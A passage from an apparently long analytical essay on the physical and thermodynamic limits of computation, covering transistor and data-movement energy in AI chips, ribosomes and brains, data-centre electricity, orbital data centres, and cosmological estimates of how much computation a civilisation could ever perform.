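Much of the gap comes from the transistors. Ordinary transistors turn their stored energy into heat each time they switch. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate that reliable switching takes at least about 100 $kT$. In their simulations, the latest transistors use 30 to 50 attojoules (30 to 50 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules) per switch, about a hundred times that minimum.

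| | Joules | Times the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound at 300 K | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | – |
| Least energy for a reliable switch | 4.1 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 144 |
| One switch of a present-day transistor | 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 97 |
| One bit operation on a Rubin site | 1.25 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 31 |

The last factor includes everything else the site needs, such as wires, control circuits, memory and cooling. Wires are a large part of it. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) cite a 2004 finding that wires accounted for about half the energy of switching. They think the share has grown since then, because transistors have shrunk while a metre of wire still stores about as much charge.

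Fetching data from separate memory chips takes far more energy than arithmetic. For NVIDIA's H100, a processor from 2022, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched from memory (a picojoule is 1,000 femtojoules). Fetching one 16-bit number would then use as much energy as 360 operations. Other estimates of the energy per bit vary widely, from about 5 picojoules in Ho and colleagues to the equivalent of 20 to 41 in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), though the latter is for chips long out of date. Even 11.68 is probably too high for Rubin, because a processor reading its memory at full speed would use 1,800 of its 2,500 watts just for those reads.

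The total spent on moving data depends on how often a program reuses each number it fetches. Liu and colleagues analysed the multiplication of two tables of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers on a B200, where every number takes part in 8,192 multiplications. Moving data used 17.9% of the energy:

| Movement | Share of energy |
|---|---|
| Reading the processor's shared on-chip memory | 8.0% |
| Reading the separate memory chips | 3.8% |
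| Passing data between the processor's two halves | 3.1% |
| Delivering data to the processing cores | 3.0% |

The remaining 82% includes background power as well as logic. By contrast, a language model that writes for a single user uses each of its stored numbers only about once per word, so fetching them can take more energy than the arithmetic. Lee (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, claims that conventional computers in general spend most of their energy on moving data, whereas brains spend most of theirs on computing. Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips, and the claim is false for at least one very common kind of work, according to Liu and colleagues' figures.

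Wasting energy also slows down chips like these. Liu and colleagues reorganised the multiplication so that data movement's share of the energy fell to 12.6%. Their version took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best one in NVIDIA's library but finished about 5% faster. The chip was at its power limit, so using less energy per cycle let it run more cycles per second.

Cooling explains little of the gap. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that cooling, power conversion and idle equipment together multiply a data centre's energy use by 1.1 to 1.5. (They also put present AI systems at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. At that rate the Rubin site would need between 1.6 and 16 gigawatts to reach its 16-bit peak, so the figure probably describes older or much less busy machines.)

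### How much better transistors can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that ordinary chips could ever reach. They write the energy per operation as

$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V^2$$

The first term is for transistors, with $Q_S$ the energy lost per switch and $N_T$ the number of switches. The second is for charging $N$ wires of average length $L$ and capacitance $C_L$ per metre to a voltage $V$. Nobody knows the best achievable values, so they chose a range for each:

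| Quantity, for one 4-bit operation | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| Transistors switched | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower figure of 30 switches comes from a multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The upper figure allows for control circuits.

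Drawing values at random from these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. The work of long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits, so Ho and colleagues divided by 16 to get the limit for 16-bit operations. That limit is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so a limit of 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would not be surprising.

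Little of that improvement has happened since. A Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> for an H100. This comparison understates Rubin's advantage because only Rubin's figure counts the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Switching to 4-bit numbers raises Rubin's figure almost ninefold, but designers can't repeat that gain many times because a number needs at least one bit.

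A chip at the typical limit would use 2.1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> joules per 4-bit operation. The multiplier that Ho and colleagues describe has the equivalent of about 64 simple gates, so each bit operation would still use roughly 1,200 times the Landauer bound.

Mamaluy and colleagues are less hopeful about ordinary chips. They want AI hardware to use between 1 and 100 femtojoules per operation, but argue that better transistors alone won't achieve this, because even the most efficient 8-bit multiplication and addition involves thousands of switches and their wiring. Ho and colleagues' limit is far lower, at 0.2 femtojoules for 4-bit numbers and about 3.4 for 16-bit ones. The estimates differ mainly because Mamaluy and colleagues start from today's switching energy of 30 to 50 attojoules, whereas Ho and colleagues assume that engineers will eventually get below one attojoule. If engineers can't,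 ordinary chips are within much less than a factor of 207 of their limit.

As an alternative, Mamaluy and colleagues prefer analogue circuits, which replace the thousands of switches with a few transfers of charge. Such alternatives have a poor record so far. In 2021, Tye and colleagues surveyed AI hardware made from novel devices and materials and found that it generally performed worse than ordinary chips and showed no trend of progress.

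Neither estimate applies to a different kind of mature technology. Ho and colleagues explicitly exclude reversible, optical and analogue chips, so their limit is a forecast for the kind of hardware that people now know how to mass-produce.

### Ribosomes and DNA

Cells contain much more efficient hardware. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, examined the *ribosome*, the molecular machine that builds proteins. It reads a strand of RNA and adds the matching amino acids to a chain one at a time. Selecting each amino acid from an even mixture of the 20 kinds takes at least $kT \ln 20$, or 1.24 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. To add each one, the cell uses four molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, which supply 3.17 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, about 26 times the minimum.

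Copying DNA is less efficient. Because DNA has four letters, the minimum energy to copy each one is $kT \ln 4$. The cell uses 12 ATP molecules per letter, which is 165 times the minimum.

The ribosome uses about 7 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules per bit of sequence, some 17,000 times less than a bit operation on a Rubin site. It is slow, adding around 20 amino acids per second in bacteria, and it performs only one task. But it shows that matter can process information reliably using a few dozen times the theoretical minimum energy, which estimates for transistors could not show.

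The factor of 26 depends on how we count. When Kempes and colleagues treated every molecule as distinguishable, even from others of its kind, the minimum energy rose by a factor of 1.6 for proteins and ten for DNA, which put DNA copying within about 16 times its minimum. They also left out the entropy that freely moving molecules lose when they join a chain. Cells look less efficient if we count only useful output, because they must replace damaged proteins. The smallest bacteria use so much energy on this that each useful amino acid takes over ten times as much energy as in the largest.

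The minimum in these calculations is the work stored in an ordered chain, and a perfect machine could recover that work by letting the chain become disordered again.

### The brain, and what counts as one operation

Brains are harder to assess because their computations are nested. A neuron exchanges signals with other neurons and also contains ribosomes that copy sequences. Kempes and colleagues point out that nobody fully understands the "software" neurons run. They cite estimates that synapses use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the Landauer bound. A bit operation on a Rubin site uses 440,000 times the bound, which is within that range.

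*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless describes the brain, with its 20 watts, as orders of magnitude more efficient than AI. It also warns that such comparisons mean something only if people state where the system ends and what they are measuring. (The brain's 20 watts, for instance, leave out the heart and lungs that keep it running.) Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power show how much depends on this:

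| If a brain's work equals | Brain's energy per FLOP | Rubin power for the same work, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs per second | 2,000 femtojoules | 6 watts |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second | 20 femtojoules | 630 watts |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPs per second | 0.2 femtojoules | 63 kilowatts |
| 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs per second | 0.00002 femtojoules | 630 megawatts |

In the first row, the computer is three times as efficient as the brain. Carlsmith thinks the speed in the second row is more likely than not to be enough. At that speed, the brain is about 30 times as efficient as the computer, or four times if 4-bit arithmetic is sufficient. The speed in the last row is barely physically possible. At body temperature, the brain's energy for each FLOP would be enough for only about seven bit erasures, so a brain made of ordinary irreversible gates could not work that fast.

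The same problem arises for machines. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts logic gates at 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> times the Landauer bound, but AI hardware as a whole at 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> times the thermodynamic limit. The larger figure is for a *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step. A token takes about 1.8 joules by this estimate, and comparing that with the erasure of between 6 and 60 bits gives the huge ratio. The token also requires about 10<sup>12</sup> FLOPs, and nobody knows how many of these a better method could avoid. (By a similar calculation, the pi record used 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> times the minimum for each digit.)

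Some hardware can appear to use less energy than the bound allows. Tye and colleagues describe an optical neural network design that could in theory multiply and add two 32-bit numbers with 5 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules. A thousand ordinary gates that each erased a bit would need at least 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules. The design violates no physical law because it combines light waves by interference, which is reversible. Generating the network's stored numbers would raise the total to an estimated 10<sup>−15</sup> joules or more.

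An inefficiency factor is useful only when stated with the operation it was measured on. If a goal is already expressed in FLOPs, 625 femtojoules per FLOP is a sound estimate for 2026. Most of the uncertainty for a goal expressed in thoughts or theorems is in how many FLOPs it requires.

### The electricity that data centres use

The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, and use by AI-focused centres to triple, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. The 2025 figure averages 55 gigawatts.

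At the Landauer bound, 485 terawatt-hours is enough for about 6 × 10<sup>38</sup> erasures at 300 kelvin. Data centres would have performed only about 1.4 × 10<sup>33</sup> bit operations even if all of them had run Rubin systems at full speed on 16-bit arithmetic. The real number must have been well below this, since most machines were older and a good deal of electricity went to storage, networks and idle servers. Bit operations are also not equivalent to erasures, because many of them erase nothing.

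If the projected growth of about 14% a year continued, then in about 110 years data centres would use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. This is close to Laughlin and Adams's forecast, but a five-year projection is very weak evidence about the next century.

Better efficiency has not reduced total electricity use. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics processors doubled about every 2.7 years over a decade and a half. If that pace holds until 2030 while electricity use doubles, the amount of computation will grow about sevenfold. *Photons = Tokens* argues that efficiency drives this growth because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile, such as translating speech as people talk or processing documents in bulk. The argument is plausible, and economists have long described the same effect with steam engines and coal, but these figures don't prove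 it. Demand might have grown almost as fast without the improvements, in which case electricity use would have risen even more.

### The matter in a data centre

Present hardware is even further from the limits on matter than from those on energy. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. If the silicon is 0.775 millimetres thick, the usual thickness of a wafer, it weighs about 1.5 grams and contains about 400 billion atoms for every transistor. Nearly all of these atoms only support the thin top layer that contains the transistors.

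The Rubin site has up to 42,000 terabytes of fast memory in about 560 racks. If each rack weighs a tonne and a half, the racks weigh 830 tonnes in total, which is the mass of about 10<sup>14</sup> carbon atoms per bit. At one bit per carbon atom, the same memory would weigh 7 millionths of a gram.

Hardware also accounts for most of what buyers pay. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at about $30,000, while running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. The price includes the maker's profit, so it overstates the materials and energy that went into the chip. But operators run chips fast and hot, instead of buying more and running them slowly, because a chip costs so much more than the electricity it uses.

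Memory has been a particular bottleneck. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron announced that it would leave the consumer market to improve supply to its larger customers, because AI data centres had caused a surge in demand. Each Rubin processor carries 288 gigabytes of the fastest type of memory, the same capacity as 18 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

Many data centres also use water for cooling. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a 100-megawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would evaporate 3,600 tonnes a day. Larger coolers can avoid most of this water loss. NVIDIA specifies that the coolant for Rubin can enter at 45 °C, and in most climates outdoor air can cool a liquid to that temperature without evaporation.

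### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres into orbit, where sunlight can be almost continuous. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 processor in November 2025. Google announced a more ambitious project the same month, in which groups of solar-powered satellites would exchange data by laser. It planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. One working processor shows that a commercial chip can run in space, but it is little evidence that a large data centre there would be practical.

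A 100-megawatt data centre in orbit would need several hundred times the power of the International Space Station. Solar panels with an efficiency of 25% would have to cover about 290,000 square metres. A radiator at 45 °C that radiates from both sides would need about 86,000 square metres, or somewhat more because it also absorbs sunlight and heat from the Earth. Cooling is therefore possible in principle, and takes less area than collecting the power. But at an assumed 5 kilograms per square metre, the radiator alone would weigh 430 tonnes, about half as much as the racks it cooled.

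The processors would use the same energy per operation in orbit as on Earth, and radiation would cause more errors for them to correct.

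## How much computation an energy supply buys, and whether to wait

Data centres in orbit would run on sunlight, but Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Sun will radiate only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. That is 1.2 × 10<sup>44</sup> joules, enough for 4 × 10<sup>64</sup> bit erasures at 300 kelvin. An agent that wants more can look for ways to use the other 99.93%, or wait until its surroundings are colder and each erasure takes less energy.

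### Getting energy out of matter

Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy, but a star like the Sun fuses only about a tenth of its hydrogen during its stable life. Matter spiralling into a black hole can release far more, because it speeds up as it falls and friction turns the motion into heat and light. By the standard formulas of general relativity, an agent could collect at most 5.7% of the infalling matter's mass as energy if the black hole doesn't spin, and 42% if it spins as fast as possible.

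Antimatter would convert all the mass to energy, but an agent would first have to make it, which takes at least as much energy as it gives back. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) imagine machines that turn ordinary matter into miniature black holes, though nobody knows how to do this. The black holes would evaporate almost at once and release their entire mass as radiation.

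| Source | Share of mass released | Joules from the Sun's mass | Erasures at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlight | 0.07% | 1.2 × 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>64</sup> |
| Fusing all of it into helium | 0.7% | 1.3 × 10<sup>45</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>65</sup> |
| Black hole without spin | 5.7% | 1.0 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>66</sup> |
| Black hole with maximum spin | 42% | 7.6 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>67</sup> |
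| Full conversion | 100% | 1.8 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>67</sup> |

Most matter isn't in stars. In Sandberg and colleagues' inventory of a supercluster, stars make up less than 1% of the mass, the gas between galaxies 14% and dark matter 85%. All the starlight the supercluster will ever produce amounts to about six millionths of its mass-energy. Dark matter might release energy if its particles annihilate one another, but physicists don't know what it consists of. Sandberg and colleagues think dark energy, which accelerates the expansion of the universe, is unusable in principle.

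The expansion also makes distant matter harder to collect. An agent that sent out probes at almost the speed of light and shipped everything home by ideal rocket would burn most of it on the way. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that 7.7% of the reachable mass would arrive, which is still 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster. Krauss and Starkman's machines beam the energy home as light instead. A round trip at light speed is possible within only an eighth of the volume the agent could otherwise observe, and the expansion weakens the returning light by another factor of eight on average. That leaves 1/64 of the energy, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules.

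### At least 10<sup>85</sup> operations

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, estimated how much a technologically mature civilisation could compute with the stars it can reach. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, the answer is at least about 10<sup>85</sup> operations, equivalent to 10<sup>58</sup> emulated human lives. We can reconstruct the calculation in round numbers:

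1. Probes reach up to 10<sup>20</sup> stars before the expansion carries the rest away. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's range as 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>.
2. A Dyson sphere around each star captures most of its light, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts for a star like the Sun.
3. Computers close to the Landauer bound turn this into about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures per second, as a shell at Earth's distance from the Sun would.
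4. Each star shines for about 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, or 30 billion years.

Multiplying 10<sup>20</sup> by 10<sup>47</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> gives 10<sup>85</sup>.

Sandberg and colleagues' inventory provides a check on this estimate. They count 1.9 × 10<sup>50</sup> kilograms of stars within reach at 99% of the speed of light, and 0.07% of that mass, converted to energy, would power 3 × 10<sup>84</sup> erasures at 394 kelvin. The two estimates agree well. But the number of reachable stars depends heavily on the probes' speed, since at half the speed of light the reachable mass is 36 times smaller. The calculation also assumes that no other civilisation is in the way and that the stars are still shining when the probes arrive. The most distant would take many billions of years to reach, by which time stars like the Sun would have burned out, though small red ones last for trillions of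 years.

The number of lives should be treated with more caution than the number of operations. Dividing 10<sup>85</sup> operations by 10<sup>58</sup> lives leaves 10<sup>27</sup> operations per life, or about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> per second for a century. But these operations are single-bit erasures. At 1,000 to 10,000 bit operations per FLOP, each mind gets between 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOPs per second, less than the 10<sup>15</sup> that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. If "operations" is read as FLOPs, the number of lives has to be reduced by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

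Bostrom presents the figure as a lower bound and says that reversible computing, colder computers and other sources of energy could raise it. If only one operation in 10<sup>15</sup> goes wrong, reversible computing alone could reduce the number of erasures needed for each mind by a factor of about twenty trillion.

Krauss and Starkman calculate an upper limit on computation. They divide their 3.5 × 10<sup>67</sup> joules by the Landauer bound at the lowest temperature the universe will reach, about 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, and get 1.35 × 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would have to stop growing within 600 years, because 400 doublings multiply it by about 10<sup>120</sup>. A network of computers that processed matter where they found it and sent back only the results would do about a sixth as much computation, since each would eventually lose contact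 with the centre. Memory has a separate limit. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* puts the number of bits accessible to any one experiment at roughly 10<sup>122</sup>, but in a crude model an ordinary computer could search only about 10<sup>61</sup> of them before most of the region receded out of reach.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* gives nearly the same number, 10<sup>120</sup>, for the most operations that the universe can have performed so far. This is not entirely a coincidence, because the lowest temperature is proportional to the expansion rate. Dividing an energy by that temperature is therefore nearly the same calculation as multiplying the energy by the age of the universe, which is how the Margolus-Levitin bound gives the maximum number of operations.

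The maximum number of erasures is 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> times the 3 × 10<sup>84</sup> that starlight could power. Extra energy accounts for a factor of only about 3,000, and lower temperature for the remaining 10<sup>32</sup>. So the agent's choice of fuel matters much less than whether it can erase bits at the lower temperature.

### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

In 1979 Freeman Dyson argued that life could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman (2000) describe his scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* before criticising it. The scheme starts from the scaling hypothesis that a copy of a living creature with all its energies halved, in surroundings at half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

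Every moment of thought then produces the same entropy at any temperature. A human gives off about 200 watts of heat at 300 kelvin, so if a moment of consciousness lasts a second, it produces roughly 10<sup>23</sup> bits of entropy. Halving the temperature halves both the energy per moment and the number of moments per second, so the power falls to a quarter.

Cooling alone is not enough, because the creature also has to get rid of its heat. The maximum power that a radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit is proportional to $T^3$, so halving the temperature cuts it to an eighth. Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, sleeping part of the time while its radiator keeps working. If the share of time it spends awake is proportional to its temperature, its average power also falls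 as $T^3$.

Suppose the temperature falls with the age of the universe as $t^{-p}$. Then

$$\text{moments} \propto \int t^{-2p}\, dt, \qquad \text{energy} \propto \int t^{-3p}\, dt$$

The number of moments grows without limit if $p$ is at most 1/2, and the energy stays finite if $p$ is more than 1/3. Any value in that range does both. Here is the case $p = 1/2$ for a mind that starts today at 300 kelvin, always awake and using 200 watts:

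| Age of the universe, in multiples of today's | Temperature at the end | Share of time awake at the end | Experience gained | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 212 K | 71% | 9.6 billion years | 5.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> J |
| 2 to 4 | 150 K | 50% | 9.6 billion years | 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> J |
| 4 to 8 | 106 K | 35% | 9.6 billion years | 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> J |
| 8 to 16 | 75 K | 25% | 9.6 billion years | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> J |
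| 1 to infinity | falls towards zero | falls towards zero | no limit | 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> J |

Each doubling of the universe's age provides the same amount of experience as the one before, using 29% less energy. The energies form a geometric series, 1 + 0.707 + 0.5 + 0.354 + ..., which adds up to 3.41 times its first term. The total for all future time is therefore less than the energy the Earth receives from the Sun in 17 minutes.

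### Why the scheme fails in an accelerating universe

Dyson's mind can't cool down faster than its surroundings do. This is no problem in a universe whose expansion slows down, because the background temperature falls as $t^{-2/3}$, as *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* points out. But our universe's expansion is accelerating. If dark energy stays constant, every observer is surrounded by a *horizon*, a distance from beyond which no signal will ever arrive. The horizon gives off faint radiation at 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin, the temperature used in Krauss and Starkman's ceiling. A radiator any colder than that would warm up again. The mind can't use this radiation as an energy source either, because cooling a body below the horizon's temperature takes more free energy than the body can supply by warming up.

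With a minimum temperature, each moment of thought uses at least about 3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> joules, so a finite energy supply allows only a finite number of moments. On the schedule in the table, the mind would reach the minimum temperature after about 10<sup>74</sup> years and would by then have had about two trillion years of experience. From then on, a single moment would last more than 10<sup>24</sup> years. If protons decay after 10<sup>34</sup> years, the mind would fall apart long before reaching that temperature, after about 760 billion years of experience.

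Krauss and Starkman argue that the scheme would fail even without a minimum temperature. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which uses some energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A radiator also stops following Dyson's formula once the wavelength of the heat is much larger than the radiator. And because an agent can collect only a finite amount of matter, its memory is finite. It must either erase old data, which uses energy each time, or keep rearranging the same data, which Krauss and Starkman don't regard as life.

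The last point applies to any informational goal. A memory of $N$ bits has $2^N$ states, so a computer that runs without erasing or receiving anything must eventually repeat a state. From then on it cycles through the same states and produces no new results, however long it runs.

Dyson replied that the argument works for analogue life, which stores information in continuous quantities. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) accepts this reply, and *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* agrees that a finite supply is enough only if life is analogue, in which case the alarm clocks need not break either. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* sides with Krauss and Starkman. The Bekenstein bound gives Dyson's reply some support. It is proportional to a memory's radius as well as its energy, so a memory that kept expanding could hold more and more information with the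 same energy. But no memory can usefully expand beyond the horizon, and *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson himself for the conclusion that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues.

### Sleeping until the universe is cold

An agent that can't compute for ever can still try to compute as much as possible. The Landauer bound is proportional to temperature, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a patient civilisation would gather its resources early, then *aestivate*, as some animals do in the hot season, and compute once the universe is colder. They offer this as an explanation of why humans see no aliens.

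The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin, and its temperature will halve roughly every 10 billion years, reaching the minimum of 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin after about a trillion years. (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion, which doesn't fit their own figure of 270 billion years for reaching 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin.) A joule will then erase 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as today. On this reckoning, the mass-energy of the Earth, used in the far future, could erase about a hundred times as many bits as the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could now. The civilisation would wake up when the temperature reaches its minimum. If the temperature fell for ever, waiting a little longer would always allow more erasures.

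The multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup> ignores the civilisation's own heat. A black sphere of radius $r$ that uses a power $P$ settles at

$$T = \left(\frac{P}{4\pi\sigma r^2} + T_{\min}^4\right)^{1/4}$$

where $T_{\min}$ is the minimum temperature of the surroundings. If the sphere is as large as a supercluster, even one watt keeps it at 2.8 × 10<sup>−11</sup> kelvin, ten billion billion times the minimum. The total number of erasures from a fixed supply is proportional to $P^{-1/4}$, so spending the energy 10,000 times more slowly gives ten times as many.

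How slowly the civilisation can spend its energy depends on how long it can last. Sandberg and colleagues work out three cases for a supercluster. In the fastest, it burns its fuel in the 10<sup>33</sup> years before protons might decay, at 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> watts and 7.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> kelvin. The printed result is 10<sup>80</sup> erasures, but these inputs give

$$\frac{Pt}{kT \ln 2} = \frac{5.7 \times 10^{21} \times 3.2 \times 10^{40}}{7.3 \times 10^{-29}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{90}$$

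so the printed exponent is probably a slip. The last two columns of the table for the slower cases also follow from their figures:

| Temperature | Power | Erasures in total | Time needed | Erasures in the first 10<sup>33</sup> years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> K | 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> W | 2.5 × 10<sup>90</sup> | 10<sup>33</sup> years | 2.5 × 10<sup>90</sup> |
| 10<sup>−8</sup> K | 10<sup>10</sup> W | 10<sup>93</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>44</sup> years | about 10<sup>81</sup> |
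| about 10<sup>−30</sup> K | about 10<sup>−75</sup> W | 10<sup>115</sup> | about 10<sup>132</sup> years | about 10<sup>16</sup> |

The coldest civilisation must wait 100 quadrillion years after every erasure for the heat to escape. By the time protons might decay, it would have erased about a hundredth as many bits as the server that set the pi record. Even this figure is generous, because at the minimum temperature heat radiation has a typical wavelength of about 100 billion light years, several hundred times the width of the supercluster. Krauss and Starkman's objection to Dyson's radiator therefore applies here too. Sandberg and colleagues call the case at 10<sup>−8</sup> kelvin more realistic, but it takes billions of times longer than protons are sure to last.

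If protons do decay on the earliest timescale, the fastest case is the best of the three, and waiting helps much less. The same fuel used today at 3 kelvin would power about 6 × 10<sup>84</sup> erasures. Waiting a little under 200 billion years would multiply that total by about 400,000, far less than 10<sup>30</sup>.

The radiator is also a problem, because a sphere the size of a supercluster, made of the 5-gram-per-square-metre film from the earlier estimates, would have three times the mass of all the ordinary matter inside it. A very coarse net might work instead, since heat at 7.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> kelvin has a wavelength of about 400 metres. A smaller radiator would be warmer, but its temperature would rise only by the fourth root of the factor by which its area was reduced.

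Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the horizon of a supermassive black hole is already far colder than the background radiation. Their formula gives 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup> kelvin for a black hole of a billion solar masses. The black hole would absorb heat at such temperatures extremely slowly, but a civilisation next to one could have some of the benefits of the far future today.

The argument for waiting also assumes that dark energy stays constant. If it grew stronger, a possibility Krauss and Starkman consider, the minimum temperature would rise with time, and a civilisation would do better to compute early.

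### One bit of negentropy erases one bit

Bennett and colleagues reject the first step of the argument for waiting, the assumption that the entropy from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. Today's universe has plenty of other places to put it.

Bennett and colleagues look for the flaw in the argument by building a model in which it would hold. In this model, a civilisation has a memory filling up with random errors, a machine that erases them, and an energy store that can do a great deal of work but can't absorb entropy, which a raised weight approximates well. The entropy can go only into the background, at temperature $T$, so each erasure takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of work from the store, and the civilisation should wait until $T$ is low.

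Real stores of energy are rarely like this. Suppose the civilisation has a litre of water at 100 °C and another at 20 °C. An ideal engine takes one joule of heat from the hot litre. It turns 0.21 joules into work and passes 0.79 to the cold litre. The eraser uses the work to pump entropy out of the memory, and the 0.21 joules end up in the cold litre as well. The number of bits erased is

$$\frac{1}{k \ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{cold}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{hot}}}\right) \approx 7.6 \times 10^{19}$$

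As the temperatures approach each other, each joule erases fewer bits, and at 60 °C the engine stops. By then it has erased about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits, which equals the negentropy the two litres had at the start. The calculation doesn't involve the background temperature, so the result would be the same in a trillion years.

It might seem that the civilisation has spent something it could have used better later. But no energy has left the water. Both litres are still far warmer than space, and an engine can exploit that difference when the background is colder. Bennett and colleagues divide the work available from a warm body beside a cold bath by the Landauer bound to get the number of erasures,

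$$N = \frac{C}{k \ln 2}\left(\beta - 1 - \ln \beta\right)$$

with $C$ the heat capacity and $\beta$ the ratio of the two temperatures. Applying it to the water before and after gives totals that differ by precisely the 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits already erased. Each erasure today costs one erasure later, at any temperature. Robin Hanson, one of the three, compares negentropy in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* to savings with no penalty for early withdrawal.

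Letting heat escape into the background too soon does reduce the total computation. Suppose a civilisation has a body at 300 kelvin while the background falls from 3 kelvin to 0.003. If it runs its engine at once, it gets 94 units of erasures, where one unit is $C/k \ln 2$. It can run the engine again after every slight fall in the background temperature, but a difference of $\Delta T$ yields only about $\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta T/T)^2$ units. A thousand such rounds would add 0.02 units in total, and more frequent rounds would add even less. If it instead waits until the background reaches 0.003 kelvin before running the engine, it gets almost 100,000 units.

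Bennett and colleagues therefore accept that waiting can be worthwhile, but only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent any wasteful exchange of heat within it or with the background. The civilisation must also have used up all the differences within that matter, until everything is at one temperature. Today's universe is far from this state. Unused sunlight eventually warms empty space, which wastes enough negentropy every second to erase more than 10<sup>49</sup> bits.

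They describe a way to keep computing even after everything has reached one temperature. The civilisation builds an insulated box and traps some background radiation in it. The radiation outside keeps cooling as the universe expands, so a second box filled later is colder than the first, and an engine running between the two can power more erasures. The entropy goes into trapped radiation, where the civilisation can still get at it. The boxes only require material for their walls, so matter with no usable energy of its own becomes valuable. They conclude that the falling temperature gives a civilisation an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including its inert parts.

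But a cubic metre of background radiation now contains only about two billion bits of entropy, so absorbing as much entropy as the two litres of water did would take a box roughly 140 kilometres across.

The reply convincingly answers the claim that aliens would be asleep. A civilisation loses nothing by using negentropy that would otherwise go to waste, and Hanson adds that starting sooner leaves more time to run slowly, which dissipates less energy per operation. But most of the erasures may still lie in the future. The two litres of water are enough to erase 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits on their own, and about 10<sup>29</sup> if an ideal engine runs between them and today's background. With a background a million times colder, the formula gives about 10<sup>35</sup>. A civilisation that followed Bennett and colleagues' advice would be active now and also store its waste heat for later.

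It may not be possible to keep heat in a box for hundreds of billions of years. Bennett and colleagues leave several problems open, including the limits of insulation, the finite size of atoms and the slow exchange of heat with a thinning background. They also warn that a finite volume of space contains only a finite amount of background radiation, which might undermine both their argument and the one they criticise.

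### A finite number of erasures

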